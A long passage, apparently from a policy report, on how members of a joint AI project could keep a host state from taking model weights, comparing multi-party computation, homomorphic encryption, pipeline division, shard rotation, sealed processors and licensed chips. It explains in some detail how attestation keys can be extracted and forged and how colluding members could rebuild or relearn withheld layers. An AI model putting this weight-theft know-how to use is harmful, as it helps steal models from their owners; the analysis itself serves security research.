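| BERT-large, 24 layers | 2,230 | 4 seconds | 1.3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 32 layers | About 3,000 | 6 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| A model with 100 layers | About 9,300 | 19 seconds | 5.4 minutes | 17 minutes |

A language model needs a new pass for each token it generates. A 1,000-token answer from the 100-layer model would therefore take almost twelve days with parties in Washington and Tokyo, even if computation took no time. The parties could process many questions in the same rounds, so the project might still get a useful amount of work from the model if nobody needed a quick answer.

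Putting all the machines in one building would reduce the delay, but it would also give the host physical possession of every share. Two neighbouring countries could instead build on either side of their border. That could work for the United States and Canada, since Seattle and Vancouver are about 200 km apart, but not for Britain, Japan or Australia with an American host.

### Homomorphic encryption

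Homomorphic encryption avoids the rounds because one party can do the whole calculation on encrypted numbers without being able to read them. In principle, the members could give the host an encrypted model and split the decryption key among themselves. The host would run the model alone but would need the key holders to decrypt each answer.

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs Llama3-8B on encrypted questions. Its encryption scheme can only add, multiply and shift encrypted numbers, so *Cerium* replaces functions such as softmax with polynomials. An encrypted number can also be multiplied only a limited number of times before it needs a computationally intensive refresh, and one 128-token question required 5,890 refreshes. The first token of the answer took 43 seconds on eight B200s (Nvidia data centre GPUs), compared with 0.02 seconds on a single B200 without encryption.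 The paper leaves efficient generation of further tokens to future work.

The table compares these results with unencrypted speeds. The unencrypted times come from Jayashankar and colleagues. They are for a 128-token question to Llama3-8B, run on an ordinary processor in the first row and on one B200 in the others, so the ratios for the other systems are rough.

| Test | Security assumption | Protected time | Unencrypted time | Slowdown |
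| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues: LLaMA-7B, one new token | Three semi-honest parties, no two colluding | About 5 minutes | 1.5 seconds | About 200 times |
| Sigma, tested by Ma and colleagues: LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | Two semi-honest parties and a dealer, none colluding | 12.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds | About 600 times |
| FuseFSS, by Ma and colleagues: same task | Same | 10.6 seconds | 0.02 seconds | About 500 times |
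| Jayashankar and colleagues: Llama3-8B, 128 tokens, one B200 | Semi-honest server that can read the weights | 241 seconds | 0.02 seconds | About 12,000 times |
| The same on eight B200s | Same | 43 seconds | 0.02 seconds | About 2,150 times |

Homomorphic encryption has improved quickly. Cerium takes 155 seconds, while an earlier estimate for the same task on four older A100 GPUs, scaled to the same question length, was 13,271 seconds. Custom chips may not add much more speed, since the fastest design in the comparison was, in simulation, only 4.4 times as fast as eight B200s.

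Cerium encrypts only the question and leaves the weights readable to the server, so it doesn't protect what a joint project needs to keep secret. Encrypting the weights as well would take more storage. Cerium uses a technique for unencrypted data to compress the encoded weights from 112 TB to 982 GB, and an encrypted number takes up twice as much space as an encoded one. Without a comparable technique for encrypted weights, even this small model might need over 200 TB.

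Key holders also could not tell an encrypted answer from encrypted weights, because all encrypted data looks random. A dishonest host could send them a piece of the encrypted weights and claim it was an answer. They would need proof that the data came from running the model, and as Jayashankar and colleagues note, homomorphic encryption does not provide this by itself. By comparison, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites overheads of under 7% for sealed processors, which explains much of the interest in hardware.

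### Training on shares

Training also requires calculating how each weight should change. Tan, Knott and colleagues (2021) moved all of this computation onto GPUs in *CRYPTGPU*. They estimated that three semi-honest parties could train AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, on a small set of images in just over a week, compared with more than a year for the previous best system.

VeilTune seems to be the most advanced example for language models. Xie and colleagues believe it is the first protocol to fine-tune a pretrained language model with the entire training step, including weight updates, in MPC. They used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with about 355 million parameters. Two semi-honest parties and a dealer trained only an adapter, on four tasks with few examples, and accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of that from ordinary training. On one task, training the adapter was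 26 times as fast as fine-tuning the whole model in MPC.

The base model in these tests was public. If a joint project copied this arrangement, the host would have a readable model with most of the project's capabilities, and the veto would cover only the improvements in the adapter.

Rounding would also be a problem for larger runs. After each multiplication, the parties must cut the result back to a fixed number of digits. The method that needs the fewest messages fails about once in two billion times when the result is 1, and more often when it is larger. Each failure produces a huge error that carries into later training steps. VeilTune detects damaged steps and skips them, but a single training step for one of the most capable models involves far more than two billion roundings, so almost every step would be damaged. The parties would have to use exact rounding instead, which requires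 more messages for every multiplication.

Even if training slowed down only as much as inference does in FuseFSS, a three-month run would take about 125 years on the same number of chips. To finish in three months, each party would need about 500 times as many chips. If calculating the weight changes takes as many rounds of communication as running the model, 100,000 training steps for the 100-layer model would involve six and a half years of waiting for messages between Washington and Tokyo, even with unlimited chips.

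The members would therefore have to train their model in readable form and convert it to shares afterward, so the host could copy it before the conversion, as with a split key. If they could prevent that, for instance by training in sealed processors, MPC would let them query the model occasionally without decrypting it. A model in daily use would need a much faster method, such as dividing its layers among several sites, but this lacks MPC's proof that one site's part reveals nothing about the rest.

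## Can a model be divided among sites so that no one holds all of it?

Pipeline division gives each member of a joint project a consecutive group of a model's layers. With nine members and a 100-layer model, the first member might hold layers 1 to 11, the second might hold layers 12 to 22, and so on. The first member's machines run a question through their layers and send the resulting numbers, called activations, to the second member. The last member's machines produce the next token of the answer.

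As in multi-party computation (MPC), any member can stop the model by switching off its machines. But the data crosses each border only once per token, so the members wait much less than they would with MPC. Even if all nine hops were as long as the one from Washington to Tokyo, they would add about eight minutes to a 1,000-token answer, compared with almost twelve days for MPC.

The members could also train a model this way. Developers already use pipeline division inside data centres, and *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) cites a test in which researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model over much slower connections and lost only about 20% in speed. Communication becomes less of a burden as models grow, because a layer twice as wide needs four times as many multiplications but sends only twice as many numbers. If a model passes on 16,000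 two-byte numbers per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, each border would carry about 300 gigabits per second in each direction, a tiny part of the capacity of a modern undersea cable.

If each member generates the random starting weights for its own layers, nobody holds the complete model, even during training. With either split keys or MPC, the host can copy the model before anyone protects it. Pipeline division would prevent this.

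### Collecting or relearning the missing layers

Each member can read its own layers, and a finished model's weights normally don't change while it is in use. A member's spies could therefore copy the other members' layers one group at a time, over several years, and assemble the full model.

The member could also keep the layers it has and train new ones to fill the gap. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) accept in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that this might take only a fraction of the original computation, but they do not measure the fraction. The two members on either side of the gap would have a head start, because they could save the numbers that go into and come out of the missing layers during ordinary use and train the replacement on them. For the model above, examples from a billion tokens would take about 64 TB, which any state could store.

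Some layers also matter more than others. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of skipping one to seven consecutive layers in three language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Skipping early layers did severe damage, and skipping the last ones did less. A member that held only a few middle layers would probably have a weak veto, because the other members might be able to retrain the model to work without those layers.

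### Shards that stop fitting together

Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised AI training, has a method that makes stolen layers harder to combine. Each participant holds a shard, meaning a group of layers, and neighbouring participants keep changing their shards in matching ways. The method is part of a plan that Long calls Protocol Learning, in which many participants contribute computing power and receive transferable rights to use the model. These rights would lose their value if anyone could take a complete copy.

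Each change uses a random matrix T and its inverse, the matrix that undoes T. Site A generates both and sends them to its neighbour, site B. A multiplies the last matrix in its shard by T, and B multiplies the inverse by the first matrix in its own shard. Both sites then delete T and its inverse and keep only the changed weights.

In this example, T has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The input to A's matrix is (1, 1), so A adds up each column of its matrix and sends the two totals to B.

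| | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rows of A's matrix | (1, 2) and (2, 3) | (4, 3) and (7, 5) |
| Numbers A sends | (3, 5) | (11, 8) |
| Rows of B's matrix | (1, 0) and (1, 2) | (0, −2) and (1, 4) |
| B's result | (8, 10) | (8, 10) |

Before the change, B calculates 3 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 8 and 3 × 0 + 5 × 2 = 10. Afterward, it calculates 11 × 0 + 8 × 1 = 8 and 11 × (−2) + 8 × 4 = 10. The result is the same because the change to B's matrix cancels the change to A's. But a thief who combined A's new matrix with B's old one would get (19, 16) instead of (8, 10).

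Each later change multiplies in another random matrix, so a thief with shards from different dates would need the product of all the matrices added between those dates. Transformers also contain shortcuts that carry a layer's input past that layer's calculations, and these tie each shard to both of its neighbours. As a result, the thief has to collect every shard within three consecutive changes.

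This works well against a small attacker in a large network. An attacker might control one machine in a thousand in a network that has 20 shards, keeps ten copies of each and assigns places at random. Over a million changes, that attacker would almost certainly see every shard at some point, but the chance of seeing them all within three consecutive changes is less than one in a trillion trillion, according to the formula that Long and colleagues derive.

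### Tests on small models

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B, which have roughly half a billion and one billion parameters. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01. Models that use less precise numbers got worse unless the site also kept a high-precision copy of its weights on disk.

With a change every 30 seconds, the Llama model took about 3% longer to answer and used 10% more GPU memory. A change every 100 steps added 1.6% to training time. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, learned as well as they did without the changes. These runs used a training method called Muon, because the more common Adam keeps records that the sites cannot convert after a change.

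The team also tried to recover a usable model by combining Llama layers taken at different moments. The combined model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that level from scratch, and reaching 17 took at least 80%. Long's 2024 paper had set a higher standard, that extraction should cost more than training from scratch.

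All the authors work at Pluralis, which has a commercial interest in the result. They tested the method only in simulations on single machines. They also assume that most participants are honest, that any attacker controls only a tiny share of the network, and that participants delete the matrices.

### A few states instead of many volunteers

A joint project would break most of these assumptions. Its members would stay for years, and each could secretly keep every matrix it exchanged with its neighbours. In a project with two sites, the changes would add no protection, because either member could convert a stolen copy of the other's shard to match its own. With nine sites in a row, the second, fourth, sixth and eighth members would together know the matrices for all eight borders. If these four colluded, they could combine shards their spies had stolen from the other five, no matter when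 each was stolen. They could also undo the changes in their saved activations and use those activations to relearn a missing shard.

Even a member without its neighbours' records might work out the missing matrices. Long and colleagues show that an attacker can calculate them by comparing activations from the same input at two different times. They consider this impractical in a network that routes inputs randomly, but a member state could ask the same long question twice. Its spies would need to record the activations at each border along with the shards.

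The amount of retraining that Long and colleagues measured is also a poor guide to how much a state would need. They put a mismatch after every layer, whereas a model divided between two countries has only one. For Llama 3.2-1B, the missing matrix at the border contains about 4 million numbers, compared with over a billion in the whole model. Learning that matrix alone would presumably take much less training.

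The method gives no protection if all the machines are seized at once. A country that hosted all of them could shut them down, which would also stop the changes to the shards, and then copy the shards with no time limit. If the shards were in nine countries, spies would have to copy them all within about 90 seconds. Each shard of a 2 TB model would be about 220 GB, so copying them that quickly would be difficult to do unnoticed.

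As with MPC, a power cut at one site stops the model. Protocol Learning deals with this by giving copies of each shard to several participants, but then no single participant can stop the model. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem". A member of a joint project could instead keep spare copies of its shard at several sites on its territory, which would protect against a local failure without weakening its veto.

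A threshold rule is harder to arrange. If any six of nine members should be able to run the model, every group of five must lack a piece that the other four all have. There are 126 such groups, so the project would have to cut the model into at least 126 pieces and give each member 56 of them. This is the same problem as Shamir's cabinet, with layers instead of locks. Worse, any five members would lack only one piece and could probably relearn it, since it would be less than 1% of the model if the pieces were equal.

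Long and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the model also rules out some safety evaluations, because nobody can inspect the weights of a model that nobody can assemble. The members could still test the model's answers.

### Keeping back the most valuable part

Refael and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, designed SLIP to divide a model unequally, so that companies could run it on customers' devices without exposing it to theft. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components that can be ranked by their influence on the result. A trusted machine keeps the few most influential components of certain important matrices, and an untrusted machine gets everything else. For some types of layer, removing fewer than ten components from one matrix raised perplexity from about 10 to thousands.

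The two machines then have to work together on every answer, and the trusted one hides the numbers it sends with random masks. Suppose a weight of 7 is split into 5 on the trusted machine and 2 on the host's machine, the input is 6, and both machines keep only the last two digits of each result. The trusted machine adds a random mask of 70 to the input and sends 76. The host calculates 2 × 76 = 152, keeps 52, and sends that back. The trusted machine has already calculated the effect of the mask, 2 × 70 = 140, and kept 40. It subtracts 40 from 52 to get 12, then adds its own part, 5 × 6 = 30, to get 42, which equals 7 × 6.

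The mask hides the input as the random numbers in a Beaver triple do. Refael and colleagues prove that a host that follows the protocol learns nothing more from these messages than it could by querying the model. Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, add a random check to catch a host that returns false results. For a 100-layer model with numbers of about 64 bits, one check per layer would miss a false answer about five times in a billion billion. They demonstrate the protocol on simple networks and leave defense against side-channel attacks, which exploit clues such as timing or power use, to whoever deploys the system.

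Both proofs assume that the host's part of the weights does not meaningfully help anyone rebuild the model. Refael and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and they tested it on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by retraining the exposed part on a public dataset. Recovery was difficult when 92% to 97.5% of the model was on the untrusted machine, but became easier when they exposed more. Their retraining method saves computation by adjusting relatively few numbers, whereas a state could afford to retrain all the exposed weights on far more data.

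In a joint project, the other members would have to operate the trusted machine outside the host's territory. If a third of the layers in a 100-layer model each needed one exchange per token, a 1,000-token answer would take about an hour between Washington and Tokyo. The trusted machine also needs complete copies of the protected matrices to prepare its masks, a step that Refael and colleagues describe as expensive. Its operator would therefore hold more of the model's value than anyone else, and the members would need to agree on who should operate it.

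### A permission for every use

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes distributing a model that works properly only with a separate permission token for each input. The user sends the owner a fingerprint of the input, and the owner uses a secret key to issue a token for that input alone. In a joint project, the members could issue these tokens together and refuse to issue one for any input.

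If a program simply checks the token before it runs the model, a user who has the whole program can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check into the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin the model. They prove this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation works for AI models. This technique rewrites a program so that it still runs but hides how it works, and it is far from practical. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that obfuscating one simple logical operation on 32 bits takes 23.5 minutes and produces a result that takes up 11.6 GB.

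Cheng and colleagues also prove that no such system can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the answers reveal what the model does. The owner would have to limit how many answers it authorises, which is awkward for a model that members want to use every day. The version the team has built, OML 1.0, only embeds secret question-and-answer pairs that help to identify unauthorised copies. This may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it does not let anyone veto the use of the model.

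Slides by Cheng (2025), in *OML*, describe a more useful design for a joint project, in which a small "critical compute" part would control access to the model while the user's machines did the rest of the work. If this part were small enough, several parties could run it together with MPC. The host could then supply most of the computing power, and the members could choose a threshold without splitting the model into 126 pieces.

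SLIP's most influential components could serve as this part, though MPC would add many more rounds of messages to each protected layer. The members would also need much stronger evidence than the Phi-2 test provides that a host with a state's resources could not relearn what they withheld. Cheng and colleagues expect the full version of OML to take years of research.

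## Can sealed processors keep decrypted weights from the host?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) would let the host's machines run a complete, decrypted model while the processor blocks the host's staff from accessing the memory that holds it. This could fix the main weakness of a split key, which is that the host gets a copy of the model the first time its use is approved. A TEE could also protect a model during training, with a small fraction of the overhead of MPC. Current chips are fairly good at keeping out a dishonest system administrator. But a host can also open the servers, and in 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment can get past the protection.

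### Releasing a key to a program

The members first agree on the program that will run the model. Each member compiles it from the source code and notes its hash, and the host stores the encrypted weights. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, a release could then go as follows:

1. The server starts and accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Each layer of software takes a hash, or measurement, of the next layer before starting it, and the processor keeps these measurements where later software can't change them.
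2. The program creates a new public and private key inside the protected area. It asks the processor for an attestation containing the measurements, the new public key and a random number from each key holder, which proves that the report is fresh.
3. Each holder checks the report. If it also agrees to the proposed use, it encrypts its share with the program's public key and sends it. The host carries the message but can't read it.
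4. With six shares, the program rebuilds the file key inside the protected area. The holders could instead send partial results of a threshold decryption, which would keep their long-term key split.
5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.
6. The permission expires after an agreed period unless six holders renew it. When it expires, the program erases the key and the weights.

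The last step needs some care, because the host controls the network, the power supply and possibly the clock. The program could count tokens or training steps instead of hours, since the host can't slow that count without slowing its own work. Restarting the server doesn't help the host either, because the program loses the key and has to ask for the shares again.

The same program could train a model and encrypt every saved copy with the members' public key before the copy leaves the protected area, leaving no readable model to steal at the end of the run.

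*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that follows nearly the same order, with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H200 GPU. A key service, itself running in a TEE, checks reports on the processor, the GPU and the AI program before it releases the decryption key. Attestation took about 1.2 seconds with everything on one machine. A single user sets the policy and the service holds the whole key, so there is no quorum. A joint project would have to replace the service with separate checks by each member.

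The tests also left out some of the checks a distrustful member would want most. The team had a pre-production machine, so they did not verify Intel's signature on the report. They also skipped any GPU measurements their software did not recognise.

EnclaveX addresses a weakness of ordinary cloud set-ups, where an administrator can use standard management software to enter a protected virtual machine and read its data. It gives the decryption key only to the AI program and disables the functions that copy the machine's memory. Members of a joint project would have to examine everything that runs inside the protected area with the same suspicion.

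The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early prototype by the think tank and the start-up Mithril Security, in which a "custodian" leases a model to a "borrower" that runs it on its own machines. The borrower can't read the weights, and the custodian gets reliable usage figures and an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. One use the paper describes is the United States leasing models to its allies. In a joint project, the host would be the borrower and the other members the custodian, though the prototype had no quorum. It also ran only on Intel processors, which made it slow, and according to the paper it still needed defences against specific hardware attacks.

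### What a key holder can check

An attestation answers some questions well and leaves others to trust.

| A key holder can check that | It has to trust that |
| --- | --- |
| A certificate links the report to the chip's manufacturer | The manufacturer certified only genuine chips, and nobody has extracted a signing key |
| The program's hash matches the one the holder calculated | The program has no flaw that leaks the weights |
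| The firmware is on the manufacturer's list of approved versions | The approved firmware has no flaw or back door |
| The report contains the holder's random number | Nobody interferes with the machine afterward |
| A GPU in confidential mode has signed its own report | That GPU is the one connected to the processor |

The hash identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. If the members overlooked a command that exports the weights, the program would still pass every check, and the host could use that command.

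For Nvidia's chips, the holder also needs the company's help. As Schambach and colleagues explain, the GPU creates a signing key when it starts and certifies that key with an identity key built into the chip. The holder asks one Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and gets reference values from another to compare with the GPU's measurements.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

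Early TEEs covered only CPUs, which are too slow for large models. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) ran a cut-down version of LLaMA-2 entirely inside an Intel TEE and got 1.81 tokens per second, compared with 17.40 on an unprotected GPU. The same CPU reached only 2.23 tokens per second without the TEE, so most of the slowdown came from using a CPU instead of a GPU.

Nvidia's confidential computing, which first appeared in the H100, joins a GPU to a processor's TEE. The processor runs a virtual machine in encrypted memory, and the software that controls the GPU runs inside it. The processor and GPU agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them. According to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the design assumes that an attacker may control all the host's software and tap the connections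 but can't get inside the chip packages.

Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they are. Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *SpliTEE*, complain that public specifications are scarce and cite sources that say GPU memory is not encrypted. Lee and colleagues trust this memory because it sits inside the package. A cloud customer might accept that, but a state with a semiconductor laboratory could try to open the package, so the members would need Nvidia to state clearly whether the memory is encrypted.

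GPU confidential computing now supports work on several GPUs, at least within one server. Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, encrypts the NVLink connections that GPUs use to exchange data, and Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200s together in June 2026. When Petrie and colleagues published their FlexHEG proposal in April 2025, they wrote that work on several GPUs was not yet supported. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support it.

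Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory in total. A trillion-parameter model would fit if it used one byte per parameter, but at two bytes it would need a second server. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of GPUs, or hundreds of servers.

The protection is much less practical at that scale. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards, but confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead pass through both servers' processors, which adds encryption and copying. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows the work, though Lee and colleagues expect encryption by the processors to become the main bottleneck. A newer standard, TDISP, would bring GPUs and network cards into the protected area and allow direct transfers again, but the hardware and software Asad and Grunseid used did not yet support it.

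### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Once the weights and the input are inside the GPU, it multiplies them at almost its normal speed. Moving data or instructions into or out of the package is slower, because one side has to encrypt them and the other has to decrypt them. Data moving between the processor and the GPU also has to be copied through an intermediate area of memory. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, transfers from the processor to the GPU slowed from 51.6 to 3.5 GB per second. At that speed, 150 GB of weights would take about 43 seconds to load instead of 3, which hardly matters if the model then stays on the GPU for days.

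Instructions matter more, because the processor sends so many. Confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor starts a calculation on the GPU. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model and eight requests at once, the processor sent about 185 such instructions for each new token, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. The delay is the same for eight requests as for one, so larger batches spread it over more requests.

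Software can avoid most of the slowdown from confidential mode by recording a sequence of instructions and sending them together. In a simplified test of 181 instructions, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the instructions separately, but only 4% longer when it sent them together.

### Overheads for running a model

Schambach and colleagues measured large overheads on a single H200, especially with few requests. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports smaller overheads on a single H100, where throughput fell by 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Asad and Grunseid reduced the loss on B200s to a few percent for most workloads by using software adapted to confidential mode.

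| Test | Model and length of question and answer | Requests at once | Throughput overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schambach and colleagues: one H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, 128 and 128 tokens | 1 to 64 | 62.8%, falling to 35.0% |
| Asad and Grunseid: one B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 64 | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid: one B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1,024 and 256 tokens | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
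| Asad and Grunseid: eight B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 32 | About 3% |
| The same | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 and 256 tokens | 32 | 14.4% |

On eight GPUs, protection slows short answers more than long ones because reading the question requires a burst of encrypted traffic between the GPUs, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they assumed the hardware was secure. Still, they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine, and even the largest slowdown they measured is far smaller than the 500-fold slowdown of the fastest MPC system for a similar model.

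### Overheads for training

In tests within one server, sealed processors also slowed distributed training only modestly. When Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, each step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only some of its parts for each token slowed by 11%. The slowdown came entirely from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. The 41-billion-parameter model slowed by 24% when it used 8-bit numbers, because calculations took up less of each step and traffic took up more. If a 13% slowdown held for a whole cluster, a three-month run would take about twelve days longer.

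Lee and colleagues had published far worse figures in January 2025. Training on four GPUs slowed by a factor of 8.68 on average, and by 41.6 for GPT-2-XL, which they trained with one example per GPU at a time. Nvidia had not released its software for protected training on several GPUs, so the team wrote its own encryption to imitate it. The imitation came within 16% of the real system on one H100, but they couldn't check it on more than one GPU.

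These results are a poor guide to Blackwell, but they show that the slowdown depends heavily on the number of transfers. In training GPT-2-XL, the GPUs exchanged their proposed weight changes 142 times per step, and each exchange involved several rounds of encryption. Grouping the data into fewer, larger transfers reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times. A joint project would probably need similar adjustments to train across many servers.

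### Attacks by someone who holds the machine

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract secrets from current Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of attack at about $170,000. According to the paper, computer hobbyists could do it.

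The team obtained Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false report for a program that runs without protection. The team also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran AI programs on an unprotected GPU while appearing to use confidential computing. On AMD's processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

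Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also required physical access. According to SecurityWeek, they worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail works with the DDR5 in current servers. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors.

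A host could get the weights without attacking the project's own servers. It could buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key in a laboratory and wait for the members to approve some harmless use of the model. A false report signed with that key would pass their checks, they would send their shares, and the host would read the weights, though the other members might never find out.

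The members could accept reports only from a list of particular chips, and Chuang and colleagues say some operators are adopting this approach. The host would then have to attack a listed machine, but a cluster of 10,000 GPUs has about 1,250 eight-GPU servers, and the host would need to compromise only one. Better protection for the attestation key would not be enough, because Chuang and colleagues also took a secret directly from a protected program without using that key.

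Other operators are starting to verify where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a protected machine is running in a particular data centre, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for machines. Verifying location makes sense for a customer who trusts a large cloud company more than an unknown operator. In a joint project, however, proof that the machine is in the host's data centre only confirms that the host has physical access to it. The members would need their own inspectors beside the servers, and the host could expel those inspectors.

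### Why the vendors' exclusion matters

AMD's response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. Intel plans none either, according to SC Media. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption, so chips already in use will stay vulnerable.

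A fix in new hardware would involve trade-offs in memory capacity and performance. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers resisted this type of attack because it varied its encryption each time it wrote to memory. But it could protect only 512 MB, enough for a model of about 250 million parameters, while the server version was designed for 1 TB. Intel has since discontinued the older version, partly because of its performance, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

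The vendors' position is reasonable for their usual customers. A cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if its staff tampered with servers, so its customers mainly need protection from hackers and curious administrators. In a joint project, the TEE has to protect the weights from the host, which also controls physical access to the servers. If the TEE is secure only when the host doesn't tamper with the hardware, the other members have little more than the host's promise not to.

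Academic designs can also look stronger than they are because they exclude some attacks. Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who can probe the server's memory, but they exclude side-channel attacks, so their design's security claims don't cover TEE.fail, which combined memory probing with a side channel.

TEE.fail attacked the server's main memory, which is outside the processor package. It did not break into a GPU, whose memory is inside its own package. But in a joint project, the key shares and the weights pass through the processor before they reach the GPU, which exposes them to this attack. A chip that received the shares and decrypted the weights inside its own package would avoid the attack, and Petrie and colleagues propose to go further by putting the AI chip and all its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure. Until something like that exists, the members would be unwise to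 release a key to a host they expect to defect. Sealed processors are still worth having against thieves and rogue employees who can't get near the machines.

### The vendor as an unlisted key holder

Even if nobody could extract a key from a chip, the members would still depend on the companies that certify the chips. In Intel's technology, a key in the processor signs the attestation, and a chain of certificates links that key to Intel's root key. Anyone with the root key could certify a signing key that had never been inside a genuine chip. A host with that signing key could answer the members' checks with a false report, just as it could with a stolen key.

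The vendor can't decrypt the weights on its own, because the members still have to send their shares. But if six members approve a restricted use, the vendor can help the host take full possession of the model. The vendor could also do this by signing firmware with a back door and adding it to the list of approved versions, which the members' checks wouldn't detect.

*Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) notes that security models generally assume the vendors are trustworthy. It calls an indiscriminate attack by a manufacturer on its own products unlikely, but warns that the risk from vendors "cannot be completely ignored". A manufacturer could also target a single joint project. One false certificate, used once, might be enough, and few people would see it.

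Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. If the United States were the host, as in Forethought's proposal, it might be able to order a vendor to cooperate and to keep the order secret, even though the veto was meant to restrain it. The other members could ask for chips from different vendors, but the host might still need help from only one. A server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU needs attestations from both, but the shares go to the processor. If the host could borrow a report from a genuine Nvidia GPU, as Chuang and colleagues did, Intel's help would be enough.

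A vendor can also block a release that the members want. If it revokes a chip's certificate, the holders' checks fail and they will refuse to send their shares. They could agree to ignore the revocation, but they could not easily tell whether the vendor made it for political reasons or because a key was stolen. If the vendor instead shut down its service, the checks would keep working for a while with stored copies of the certificates, which Schambach and colleagues used in their tests.

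Members could reduce the vendor's power by sending observers to the factory to record each chip's public key, and then accepting only those keys. A false certificate for an unlisted chip would then be useless. But the observers would have to be sure that no copy of a chip's private key left the factory, and that the finished chip matched the approved design. Members could also insist on firmware whose source code they can inspect and compile themselves.

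## How could chips refuse a training run that lacks the required signatures?

Split keys and sealed processors protect existing models, but they don't stop the host from training a new one. To prevent that, the members would need chips that won't work on a large run until enough key holders have signed for it. A chip that checks for a signed licence could be built with current technology. It is much harder to build one that can identify which run it is working on, and without that the members can only ration the host's total computing power.

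### From request to expiry

Suppose a developer in a nine-member project wants to train a model on 100,000 H100s for three months. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would carry out about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, a complete licensing system might work as follows:

1. The developer submits a declaration with a hash of the training code, the identity number of every chip and a limit of 3 × 10²⁶ operations.
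2. The key holders examine it. Six of them agree and sign a licence for the first week, which covers about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations.
3. Each chip checks the signature against a public key that it already stores. It also checks that its own number is on the list, that the code matches the hash and that the licence is new.
4. The chips start work and subtract each operation from their allowance.
5. Before the allowance runs out, the developer asks for another week. The key holders can look at test results before they sign again.
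6. If fewer than six sign, the chips use up what is left and stop.

The members would also have to encrypt the partly trained weights, or the host could continue training them on chips without a lock.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any such system into licences, meters that track the work, and throttles that stop or slow the chip. Engineers could put these parts into the firmware of existing chips, into thousands of small circuits on a new chip, or into a separate processor beside the chip. Only the design with a separate processor would include a serious attempt to check the code.

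### A licence check in existing firmware

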